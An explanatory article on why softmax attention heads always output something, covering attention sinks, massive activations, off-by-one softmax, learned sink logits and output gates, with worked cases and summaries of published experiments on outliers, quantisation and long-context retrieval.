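# Changes to softmax attention that let heads stay silent or cancel irrelevant attention

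## Why an ordinary attention head always outputs something

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It moves information between tokens through an operation called attention. In standard attention, a function called softmax turns raw scores into weights that always add up to one. Each unit of attention, called a head, therefore passes something on for every token, even when the text contains nothing useful to that head. Researchers have proposed several changes, which do not all fix the same problem: an extra term in the softmax formula, gates that shrink what a head takes in or outputs, the subtraction of a second set of weights, and a sigmoid function that scores each token separately.

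### From scores to an average

The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer adds its results to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Part of each layer consists of parallel attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads. For each token, a head scores the visible tokens, which in a language model are the token itself and all those before it. The head converts these scores into weights, then sums one vector from each visible token, multiplied by that token's weight.

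The token that a head is currently updating is the query token. One learned matrix turns its vector into a query q. Two others turn each visible token's vector into a key kⱼ, which determines how well that token matches the query, and a value vⱼ, which is the content on offer. The raw score for token j, its logit, is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the number of entries d in each:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

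Softmax turns the logits of the n visible tokens into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then computes

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

and a last learned matrix maps y back to the size of the residual stream, where the layer adds it to the query token's vector.

An exponential is always positive, so every weight is positive. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights total exactly one. The output y is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors. It comes out near zero only if the values happen to cancel, or if nearly all the weight sits on a token whose own value is close to zero. Adding the same number to every logit, or subtracting it, changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no set of logits can bring the total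 weight below one, even when no token is relevant.

### Three separate faults

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the problem. In Case A, a head has one relevant token at logit 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens at logit 0. In Case B, all 1,001 tokens are irrelevant, and each has a logit of −4.

Case B is an example of forced mixing. All the logits are equal, so each token gets a weight of 1/1,001, and the head adds the average of 1,001 irrelevant value vectors to the query token. The result would be the same if every logit were −40. The head lacks abstention, the ability to output nearly nothing for a given query token.

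In Case A the head finds the relevant token, but the irrelevant tokens together take most of the weight. The relevant token contributes exp(5), about 148, to the denominator, and the 1,000 irrelevant tokens contribute 1 each. The relevant token therefore gets a weight of 0.129, and the rest share 0.871. This weight on irrelevant tokens while the head also attends to a relevant one is called attention noise. It grows with the length of the text. The relevant token would keep 0.937 of the weight among 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.597 among 100, and less than 0.015 among 10,000. To keep 0.9 among 1,000, it would need a logit of about 9.1, plus another 2.3 for each further tenfold increase in irrelevant tokens. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that the finite vocabulary bounds the spread of the logits, so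 attention over the whole context must lose its sharpness once the context is long enough.

How much harm attention noise does in a head depends on the values as well as the weights. If the 1,000 irrelevant values in Case A all had length one and pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a vector of length about 0.03, compared with 0.129 from the relevant token. But Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) report in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that token vectors in trained models tend to point in partly similar directions. Any component that the irrelevant values share does not cancel, and it enters the output with their full combined weight of 0.871.

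The remaining fault would persist even if the weights were perfect. If the relevant token's logit in Case A is raised to 50, practically all the weight goes to that token, but the head then copies its whole value vector, including any parts that aren't useful. Models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features overlap. A value vector that carries the fact a head needs will also carry traces of unrelated features. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) points out that a weighted average passes on this interference as fully as the signal. The head lacks the ability to weaken a value based on its content, whatever weight the value receives. Wang calls this ability "noise filtering", which invites confusion because the noise is inside the values and is unrelated to the 0.871 in Case A.

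It is safer to treat these problems separately, although people often discuss them as one problem with softmax. A change that lets a head stay silent in Case B may not help with the many tokens in Case A or with the contents of a single value vector.

### How trained models get round forced mixing

Trained models learn to keep a head nearly silent without any change to the formula, by putting most of its attention on a token whose value is close to zero. Suppose Case B gains an extra token at the start of the text, with a logit of 7.5 and a tiny value vector. The weights still sum to one, but this token takes 99 percent of the total and adds almost nothing to the output. The 1,001 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1 percent, so the head's output shrinks to about a hundredth of what it was.

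A token that plays this role is called an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues coined the name, but researchers had already described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention" and as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between how much weight a token receives and how little meaning it contributes, so a large weight alone does not make a token a sink. The sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker that opens every text.

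Sinks are common. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token an average weight above 0.3. On ordinary text, 77 percent of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99 percent of those in Llama 3 8B had one. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the text, since the figure for Llama 3 8B was still 91 percent on random tokens. But when the input was a single repeated token, the sinks vanished from the Llama and Mistral models tested. Every copy then has the same internal vector as the first, so no token stands out and the weight spreads.

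In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, as the loophole requires. Its key is also short, but the token still gets a large attention weight because the key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Its vector in the residual stream, by contrast, is very large.

Massive activations are hidden values far larger than the rest, confined to a few entries in the vectors of a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise and contribute to the attention sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. That map moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token alone) amplify greatly. The resulting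 large values persist in the residual stream through the middle of the network until late blocks cancel them. Before each attention step, the network rescales every vector to a standard length. If a few entries are huge, this shrinks the others to nearly zero, leaving almost the same sparse vector in every text. Its key is also almost constant, so heads can learn queries that match it reliably.

Massive activations are one way for sinks to form, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues showed this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch. In the ordinary model, 46.0 percent of heads had sinks and the largest activation reached 3,818. An extra normalisation step at the end of each block cut the largest activation to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with sinks, which was 44.7 percent. With a different, entry-by-entry form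 of normalisation, the largest activation was only 153, yet sinks were more common, at 61.0 percent.

Gu and colleagues also tested what a sink is for by training models of about 60 million parameters with altered attention. They gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value at zero. With this change, 73 percent of heads had a sink on the added key and none had one on the first token, compared with 18 percent on the first token without the added key. Prediction error on held-out text hardly changed, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 without the key. They then replaced the zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length. At a length of 20, only 1.5 percent of heads still used the added key, and 26 percent had a sink on the first token. Adding a value vector without a key made no real difference. A sink apparently gives a head somewhere to put attention weight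 without adding anything to its output.

Their other comparison tested the sum-to-one rule. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid but still divided by the total, 30 percent of heads had sinks. The figure fell below 1 percent when they dropped the division, so that the weights no longer had to add up to any particular total. These are small models, but the two versions differ in little except the normalisation, so that is the most likely explanation for the drop.

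### Why silence might be useful

A place to put attention weight with little effect is useful only if a head should sometimes stay silent, for example because it has a narrow job. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that they compare to an if-else statement. It activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head makes almost no change by default and a large one after an apostrophe.

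Barbero and colleagues' larger argument is that sinks limit over-mixing across the whole network. Attention mixes tokens together, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer, without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between token vectors are known to shrink exponentially with depth. Barbero and colleagues measure over-mixing by how much a small change to one token's starting vector can alter another token's final vector. Their upper bound on this sensitivity adds up all the paths that information can take between the two tokens, moving from token to token across layers. Each path counts as the product of the attention weights along it (summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection), and the bound multiplies the total by a constant that grows with depth. Attention to a sink leaves less weight for the paths between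 ordinary tokens. On this account, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, because they have more paths along which tokens can mix.

The evidence mostly supports this, though some of it is weak. In models of roughly 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks after training on contexts of 128 tokens and many after training on longer ones, with similar prediction error throughout. In the Llama 3.1 family, by a stricter standard that requires an average weight above 0.8 on the first token, 46 percent of heads had sinks in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion and 78 percent in the 405-billion. But those models differ in depth, width and number of heads, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks strengthened with size in only one of the five model families they examined.

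In the most direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a sentence given to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. It spread much further when they had removed the opening marker, and the attention patterns became visibly smoother. But removing the marker may also break the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could come from similar damage.

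The over-mixing argument also has a gap, because denser attention does not have to make tokens more alike. Súkeník and colleagues analyze a single attention step, including the residual connection, and show that the value and output matrices can in principle counteract the mixing. In the four pretrained models they checked, however, this seldom happens, and in most heads tokens do become more similar as attention becomes more even. Still, over-mixing gives a head reason only to stop moving information *between* tokens, and a head could do that by having each token attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention and find it common in trained models. A diagonal head still writes a transformed copy of the token's own vector.

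They argue that sinks are more common than diagonals because, across a wide range of settings, a sink takes smaller weights to represent, and standard training penalises large weights. They also prove, under mild conditions that they verify in pretrained models, that a head outputs zero for some of its tokens exactly when it has a sink. Although a diagonal is enough to prevent mixing, a softmax head needs a sink to abstain by outputting zero.

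### A task that no softmax model can solve without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simple task modelled on heads like the apostrophe one. Each sequence begins with a marker that has no content. Of the tokens after it, one at a random position is flagged as the trigger and the rest are flagged as ordinary. Each of these tokens also has content numbers, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density. At the trigger, the model must average the content numbers of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker. At every other position, it must output zero. The model's error is its largest error over all possible sequences and positions.

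The theorem for one layer guarantees an error threshold for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ. Every one-layer softmax model with error below that threshold puts at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the marker at every position except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sequences.

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that an accurate model, at some ordinary position, leaves a real share of its weight on tokens with content. The output there has to be almost zero, so the value matrix must shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing. This has to hold for a whole range of possible contents, including two tokens that differ clearly in one content number and are otherwise alike. If each of these tokens is placed in turn right after the marker and just before the trigger, the correct average at the trigger differs between the two sequences. But the value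 matrix has shrunk both tokens to almost nothing, so the model's two outputs match in a direction where the correct answers differ, which contradicts the assumption that the model is accurate. A head that has to report content when triggered must therefore keep its values intact, so it can stay silent only by sending its weight to a token without content, which becomes the sink.

The result is weaker for networks with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more ordinary positions, but the theorem does not specify which. Ran-Milo saw this pattern in small models trained on 16-token sequences. In a one-layer model, nearly all the weight went to the marker whenever no trigger was present. In a model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none.

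ReLU attention, by comparison, replaces softmax with a function that keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Ran-Milo gives an explicit one-layer solution that has exactly zero error and never puts any weight on the marker. At the trigger, every token except the marker gets the same positive score. At all other positions every score is zero, so the weights and the output are zero too. Ran-Milo does help the ReLU model by dividing its weights by the number of tokens, which it needs to form an average, but says the same scaling would not free softmax from its sink. ReLU models trained on the task also developed no sinks.

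How far these results apply to real language models depends on the assumptions. The theorems cover only attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, although the multi-layer experiments did include residual connections. Language models are trained to reduce average error, so they can make rare mistakes that a worst-case standard forbids. Súkeník and colleagues object to a further condition, that any two tokens that can occur together somewhere in a sequence must also be able to occur together in second and third place. The proof needs this condition for the step that moves tokens to the front, but ordinary text does not satisfy it. They show that Ran-Milo's main theorem follows from their own more general result, and their analysis of sinks drops the condition and accounts for token positions. The central claim therefore still holds, at least for heads that really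 must output zero.

The argument also applies beyond softmax. Ran-Milo notes that it requires only that the weights' total never falls below some fixed positive amount and that adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. Any new formula that meets both conditions will still need a sink on this task. The argument doesn't apply to ReLU attention because its total weight can drop to zero.

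## Adding one, or a learned number, to the softmax denominator

A much smaller change than ReLU attention also lets the total weight approach zero. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, proposed keeping the exponential and adding 1 to the denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Miller argued that softmax suits a forced choice, such as picking the next token from a vocabulary, whereas a head's contribution should be optional.

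When some logits are large, the extra 1 is tiny next to their exponentials and changes almost nothing. It matters when all the logits are very negative. If they all fall by the same amount towards minus infinity, the off-by-one weights go to zero, while the ordinary softmax weights stay the same. Ran-Milo's proof that a model needs a sink therefore does not cover this formula.

Since 1 is exp(0), the formula gives the same result as ordinary softmax with one more visible token, whose logit is zero and whose value vector is all zeros. This imaginary token takes a share of the weight but adds nothing to the output, so it serves as an attention sink in place of a real token.

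### A learned threshold

The imaginary token's logit need not be zero in every head. The natural generalisation replaces the 1 in the denominator with exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use this learned number, called the sink logit. Setting b = 0 gives Miller's formula.

A short calculation shows what the extra term does. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' logits, and let L = log Z, known as the log-sum-exp. Then

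exp(sⱼ) / (Z + exp(b)) = [exp(sⱼ) / Z] × [Z / (Z + exp(b))]

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the second factor by Z turns it into

1 / (1 + exp(b − L)) = σ(L − b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which rises from zero to one and equals one half at x = 0. A head with a sink logit is therefore exactly an ordinary softmax head whose output passes through a gate. The gate is half open when L equals b and closes as L falls below it. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, and Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, both derive this identity.

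The extra term in the denominator scales every token's weight by the same factor, so the ratio between any two weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), as in ordinary softmax. For a given set of logits, the head's output becomes shorter but keeps its direction. This lets the head output nearly zero, but it shrinks the relevant token's contribution as much as the irrelevant tokens' contributions. It also doesn't filter the contents of the value vectors.

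Lowering every logit by the same amount has no effect in ordinary softmax, but with the extra term in the denominator it shrinks the head's output toward zero. A head can do this if its keys share a common component, because a query that points away from that component lowers every logit. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, tracked the average product of queries and keys while training models with 3 billion parameters. This average fell steadily under ordinary softmax, and the sink logit strengthened the trend.

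Ordinary heads with a first-token sink already have nearly the same gate. If the first token's value is close to zero, the output is the average over the other tokens multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. Fu and colleagues show that this multiplier is σ(L′ − s₁), where L′ is the log-sum-exp over the other tokens and s₁ is the first token's logit. When they set the first token's value to exactly zero in existing models, performance barely dropped.

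The one difference favours the ordinary sink, whose threshold can change from one query token to the next because its logit s₁ is a product of the query and the first token's key. The learned sink logit b is the same for every query token, and Bae and colleagues criticise it for this. The gate still responds to the input, because L depends on the query and on every visible key, but in their trained models the total weight per query covered only a limited range below one.

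### The two cases with numbers

In Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens at logit −4), the exponentials add up to 18.3, so the off-by-one formula gives these tokens a total weight of 18.3/19.3, or 0.948, barely less than the 1 they get under standard softmax. For the total to fall below one half, the exponentials must add up to less than 1, which requires the tokens' shared logit to be below about −6.9. A sink logit of 5 cuts the total to 0.110.

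In Case A (one relevant token at logit 5 and 1,000 irrelevant ones at 0), neither version helps, because the relevant token still gets only about 13 percent of the head's total attention weight, whatever that total is.

| | Ordinary softmax | Off-by-one (b = 0) | Sink logit (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B: total weight | 1 | 0.948 | 0.110 |
| Case A: total weight | 1 | 0.999 | 0.886 |
| Case A: weight on the relevant token | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.114 |
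| Case A: weight on irrelevant tokens | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Case A: relevant token's share of the total | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 |

Abstention also weakens as the text gets longer, because L grows with the number of tokens. With b = 5 and irrelevant logits of −4, the total returns to one half at about 8,100 tokens and reaches 0.925 at 100,000. The head would have to learn a higher b or lower logits to stay silent in long texts.

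The same property makes the gate a poor detector of relevance. A single token with a logit of 6.9 gives the same L as 1,000 tokens with a logit of 0, so the gate opens equally wide for one strong match and for many weak ones. Diffuse attention closes the gate only if the scores are low enough to offset the number of tokens, though Gollapudi and colleagues describe the gate as closing when attention is diffuse.

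### Miller's prediction about outliers

Miller's main interest was compression. Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's numbers at low precision, but a few huge activations widen the range the stored numbers must cover and leave little precision for the rest. Miller cited a finding by Qualcomm researchers that more than 97 percent of these outliers occur at whitespace and punctuation, and blamed softmax for forcing heads to put weight on such tokens. The Qualcomm paper, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), had proposed a clipped softmax that can give weights of exactly zero, but Miller objected that clipping also produces a zero gradient, which training cannot learn from. Miller was "99.44% sure" that the off-by-one formula would end the outlier problem, but reported no experiments and invited readers to run them.

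Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a Llama 2-style model with 130 million, all on web text in sequences of at most 256 tokens. They measured outliers by kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme.

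Off-by-one softmax alone did not bring the kurtosis down to normal, so Kaul and colleagues looked for another cause and settled on Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each parameter using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. They suspected that this lets a few coordinates receive disproportionately large updates. Plain gradient descent, which keeps no such averages, gave a kurtosis close to 3 but learned much more slowly. Their alternative, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. This makes it harder for any single coordinate of the model to accumulate unusually large updates.

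They trained the two smaller GPT2 models and the Llama 2 model with all four combinations of softmax and optimiser. The effects of softmax and optimiser are easy to tell apart in the results for the two models with 130 million parameters. "First token on top" is the share of query-head pairs in which the first token gets the most weight.

| Training setup | GPT2: first token on top | GPT2: kurtosis at first / other tokens | Llama 2: first token on top | Llama 2: kurtosis at first / other tokens |
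|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, Adam | 52.7% | 515 / 142 | 10.5% | 435 / 170 |
| Off-by-one, Adam | 2.4% | 175 / 144 | 1.6% | 208 / 181 |
| Ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446 / 20 | 10.3% | 436 / 170 |
| Off-by-one, OrthoAdam | 1.9% | 10 / 7 | 1.7% | 4 / 7 |

Off-by-one softmax removes the first-token sink whichever optimiser is used. It also cuts the outliers at the first token by half or more, but does not reduce those at other tokens. On its own, OrthoAdam reduces the outliers at other tokens in GPT2 but has no effect in the Llama 2 model. Only the combination of the two brings the kurtosis close to normal everywhere. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly differs between the setups, ranging from 22.7 to 23.1 in GPT2 and from 17.2 to 17.4 in Llama 2.

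Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and outliers are unrelated problems with separate solutions, but their results suggest some connection. The outliers can remain after the sink disappears, but they did not fully disappear in any model that kept its sink. In shorter runs with the GPT2 model, the kurtosis was 3.0 with off-by-one softmax, OrthoAdam and a simplified normalisation step that has one learned scale instead of one per coordinate. It rose to 323 when they put ordinary softmax back, and to 381 when they gave the normalisation step its separate scales again. Miller was therefore right that softmax contributes to outliers, but wrong that correcting it would be enough to remove them.

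Kaul and colleagues found that combining off-by-one softmax with OrthoAdam greatly reduced the damage from compressing a GPT2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they stored the weights in 4 bits each, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 with ordinary softmax and Adam, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with off-by-one softmax and OrthoAdam. They did not report quantisation results for off-by-one softmax alone, so these figures don't show how much it contributed.

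*Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of memory retrieval that includes off-by-one softmax as a special case. In tests on four models for language, images and time series, the method also reduced outliers by a useful amount but was far from eliminating them. Average kurtosis fell by about 22 percent and the largest output value by about 26 percent.

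### Where the first-token sink survives

The sink nearly disappeared in Kaul and colleagues' models, but this has not happened in every other setting. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), by Xiao and colleagues, compares three 160-million-parameter models trained under identical settings. One used ordinary softmax, one used the off-by-one formula, and one had a learned extra token at the start of every text. The off-by-one formula eased the problem, but the model still relied on other initial tokens as sinks. The learned token worked better.

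Text length may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose all visible tokens have equal logits. With 256 tokens, as in Kaul and colleagues' training, off-by-one softmax gives them less than half the weight in total once their logits fall below about −5.5. With 4,096 tokens, the threshold is −8.3. A real first token with an adjustable key can be a much stronger sink than the fixed logit of zero in off-by-one softmax.

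A learned b doesn't always displace the first token as the sink, even though it should remove that handicap. The company MiniMax tested one in a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion of them active for each token. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned b took most of the sink-like weight in some heads, while the first token remained the dominant sink in others. Perplexity on a set of agent tasks didn't consistently improve, and MiniMax left the learned b out of its final design. The model used attention that selects only some blocks of earlier text, so the result may not hold for models that attend to all earlier text.

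Bae and colleagues likewise found that a sink logit reduced the first token's weight in a 1-billion-parameter model but left it substantial. Fu and colleagues, however, report no first-token sink in the models with sink logits that they plotted.

A first-token sink may remain because the threshold b is the same for every query. The extra zero-value key that Gu and colleagues tested displaced every first-token sink, but that key was a learned vector, so its logit varied with the query. A sink logit also has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token for this purpose.

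The effect on prediction error is small. In Wang's paired comparisons, a sink logit lowered it by 0.005 to 0.019. For comparison, the small models in Gu and colleagues' experiments had an error of about 3.7.

### A test on a million tokens

The identity shows that a sink logit can't reduce attention noise relative to the signal for a *given* set of logits, but training with one might still produce better logits. Fu and colleagues argue that it does. In an ordinary model, they say, queries must stay close to the first token's key and the other keys must stay away from it, which leaves less room to tell the other tokens apart. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of queries and keys from existing models, and those models differ in much more than their attention formula.

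A layer could also benefit even if no single head does, because it adds up the outputs of all its heads. Silencing the noisy heads while leaving the accurate ones open would improve the total. But noise from many tokens raises L, which tends to keep the gate open in the heads that should close.

Gollapudi and colleagues tested a sink term on a task with severe attention noise. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to read a collection of documents and a search query, then generate the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. The collection held 256 documents during training and up to 10,000, or nearly a million tokens, at test time. On MS MARCO, a standard set of web searches, the model's first answer was correct for 95.8 percent of queries with 500 documents and for 0.2 percent with 10,000.

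Measurements inside the model show Case A on a large scale. In layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer, the part of the attention output that came from the correct document fell from 0.91 of the output's length to 0.01. The whole output shrank by only 36 percent, so the layer still produced a large output, but from the wrong documents. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal, the typical weight on the correct document dropped from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. The collection was 20 times larger, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the correct document's logits relative to those of the others.

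Gollapudi and colleagues then trained a version with a sink term that had one learned number per layer instead of one per head. During training, they raised the threshold with the logarithm of a randomly chosen collection size to offset the growth of L. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2 to 2.5 percent on MS MARCO and from 0.5 to 1.0 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require two documents. The weight on the correct document in the retrieval heads was still negligible, at 0.0034.

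On LIMIT, a benchmark of short biographies that the model had not trained on, the sink term lowered accuracy from 35.4 to 25.2 percent with 46 biographies and from 9.4 to 5.1 percent with 500.

Gollapudi and colleagues switched the gate off at test time, so these results measure how training with a sink changed the rest of the model. When they switched it back on for MS MARCO, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose only from 2.5 to 2.8 percent. They also added the sink to a model already trained with ordinary softmax, so a model trained with a sink from the start might do better.

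Changing the ratios between weights helped far more. A method called SSMax multiplies every logit by s log N, where s is a learned number and N is the collection size. If the correct document scores Δ above a typical competitor, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which does not shrink as N grows, provided that sΔ is greater than 1. With SSMax, accuracy on MS MARCO with 10,000 documents rose to about 17 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for a conventional search model built on the same base. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores gave 18.8 percent. Even SSMax left the correct document with only about 2 percent of the weight in the retrieval heads, because the scores of the competing documents rose too.

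## Gates on the output of each head

An output gate computes, for each query token, how much of the head's output to keep. This gives the network finer control than a sink logit, which sets one threshold per head for all query tokens. The gate leaves softmax unchanged and acts after the weighted sum.

Let x be the query token's vector, taken from the residual stream after the usual normalisation step, and let y be the head's weighted average of value vectors. The simplest gate is one number per head:

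g = σ(w · x)

y′ = g y

Here w is a learned vector, and the sigmoid σ keeps g between zero and one. The head then passes y′ to its output matrix in place of y. A finer version replaces w with a learned matrix W, which produces a separate gate value for each dimension of y:

y′ = σ(Wx) ⊙ y

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of these gates. In their model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters. One gate per dimension adds 201 million, which is 128 times as many because each head's output has 128 dimensions. They report that gating slows the model by less than 2 percent.

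### What the gate can silence

In Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens), a gate of 0.05 reduces the output to a twentieth of the average that softmax produces. This reduction doesn't depend on the length of the text. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the multiplier would still be 0.05, whereas the total weight under a sink logit of 5 would rise to 0.925.

The gate doesn't help in Case A (one relevant token at logit 5 and 1,000 irrelevant ones at 0). At g = 0.05, the relevant token has an effective weight of 0.006 and the irrelevant tokens have a combined weight of 0.044. At g = 0.9, these weights are 0.116 and 0.784. The relevant token's share of the total is 13 percent at both gate values.

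A gate per dimension is slightly more flexible than a single gate for the whole head. It can't change any token's share of the weight, but it can keep the dimensions in which the relevant value happens to be strong and drop others. It chooses these dimensions based only on the query token, so it can't filter values by their content.

The gate doesn't depend on the keys, so it may not reflect whether any of them match the query. Suppose a head copies whatever followed the previous mention of a name. The current token's vector shows that the token is a name, but may not show whether the name has appeared before. With a sink logit, the head's output would be close to zero if no key matched, because all its logits would be low. An output gate would have the same value whether or not a key matched, so the head would either lose real matches or pass on an average of irrelevant values, unless it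 used an attention sink. How much this matters depends on what earlier layers have written into the query token's vector.

### A gate designed for compression

In the 2023 paper *Quantizable Transformers*, researchers at Qualcomm tested a gate of this kind alongside their clipped softmax. They wanted models that are easier to quantise, and they traced the outliers that make quantisation hard to heads that need to add almost nothing to the output. Such a head uses tokens like full stops as sinks, and softmax gives the other tokens weights near zero only if their logits are far below those of the sinks. A normalisation step limits the size of the vectors that enter attention, so the preceding feed-forward block has to output huge values in a few dimensions to create that gap. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so training keeps making the outliers larger.

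The gate was one number per head, computed from only that head's slice of the token's vector. In BERT, an early language model from Google, a slice has 64 entries, so with a bias term each gate has 65 parameters. Together, the gates make up less than 0.009 percent of the model's parameters.

They trained BERT, three sizes of Meta's OPT language model and a small image classifier, then converted the weights and activations to 8 bits. Lower perplexity and higher classifier accuracy are better.

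| Model | Full precision: ordinary / gated | 8-bit: ordinary / gated | Largest activation: ordinary / gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109M (perplexity) | 4.49 / 4.45 | 1,294 / 4.65 | 735 / 39 |
| OPT, 125M (perplexity) | 15.84 / 15.55 | 21.18 / 16.02 | 340 / 9 |
| OPT, 350M (perplexity) | 13.19 / 13.01 | 37.52 / 14.42 | 253 / 65 |
| OPT, 1.3B (perplexity) | 12.13 / 12.21 | 989.6 / 29.95 | 428 / 67 |
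| Image classifier, 22M (accuracy, %) | 80.75 / 81.01 | 69.24 / 79.82 | 359 / 80 |

The gate helped with compression in every model, but only partly solved the problem at 1.3 billion parameters, where 8-bit perplexity was still more than twice the full-precision figure. The gains at full precision were small and disappeared in the largest model, and the Qualcomm team was cautious about claiming that even larger models would benefit.

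The gate's starting value also affected the results. Models whose gates began almost open behaved like ordinary models and kept their outliers, even though the gates could have closed later. Starting the gates almost shut reduced the outliers but made the models' predictions worse. Starting values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for BERT, and values between 0.1 and 0.5 worked for the image classifier.

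### Gates in larger language models

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, instead arrived at the gate while studying Switch Heads, in which each token selects among several value matrices, using a sigmoid score for each. In their tests, Switch Heads worked best with a single matrix, which left nothing to select, so the sigmoid only scaled the values. This suggested that the scaling was responsible for much of the benefit.

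They then compared over 30 variants, mostly in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of 128 parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. The model has 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and they trained each variant on 400 billion tokens. To check that the gate did more than add parameters, they also enlarged the ordinary model in three other ways. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

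| Model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50M | 5.979 | 59.78 | 52.16 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201M | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| 4 more experts | 400M | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |
| One gate per head | 1.6M | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| One gate per dimension | 201M | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |

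The strongest evidence for gating comes from the variant with one gate per head, which adds less than a hundredth as many parameters as the extra query heads and lowers perplexity about three times as much. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence because the tables give single figures with no spread across repeated runs, and MMLU varied by more than a point among the three enlarged models.

Qiu and colleagues also trained ordinary "dense" models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward blocks of the gated versions to keep the parameter counts equal. The gate helped these models too, but usually less. In the longest runs, on 3.5 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised the MMLU score from 59.10 to 59.61.

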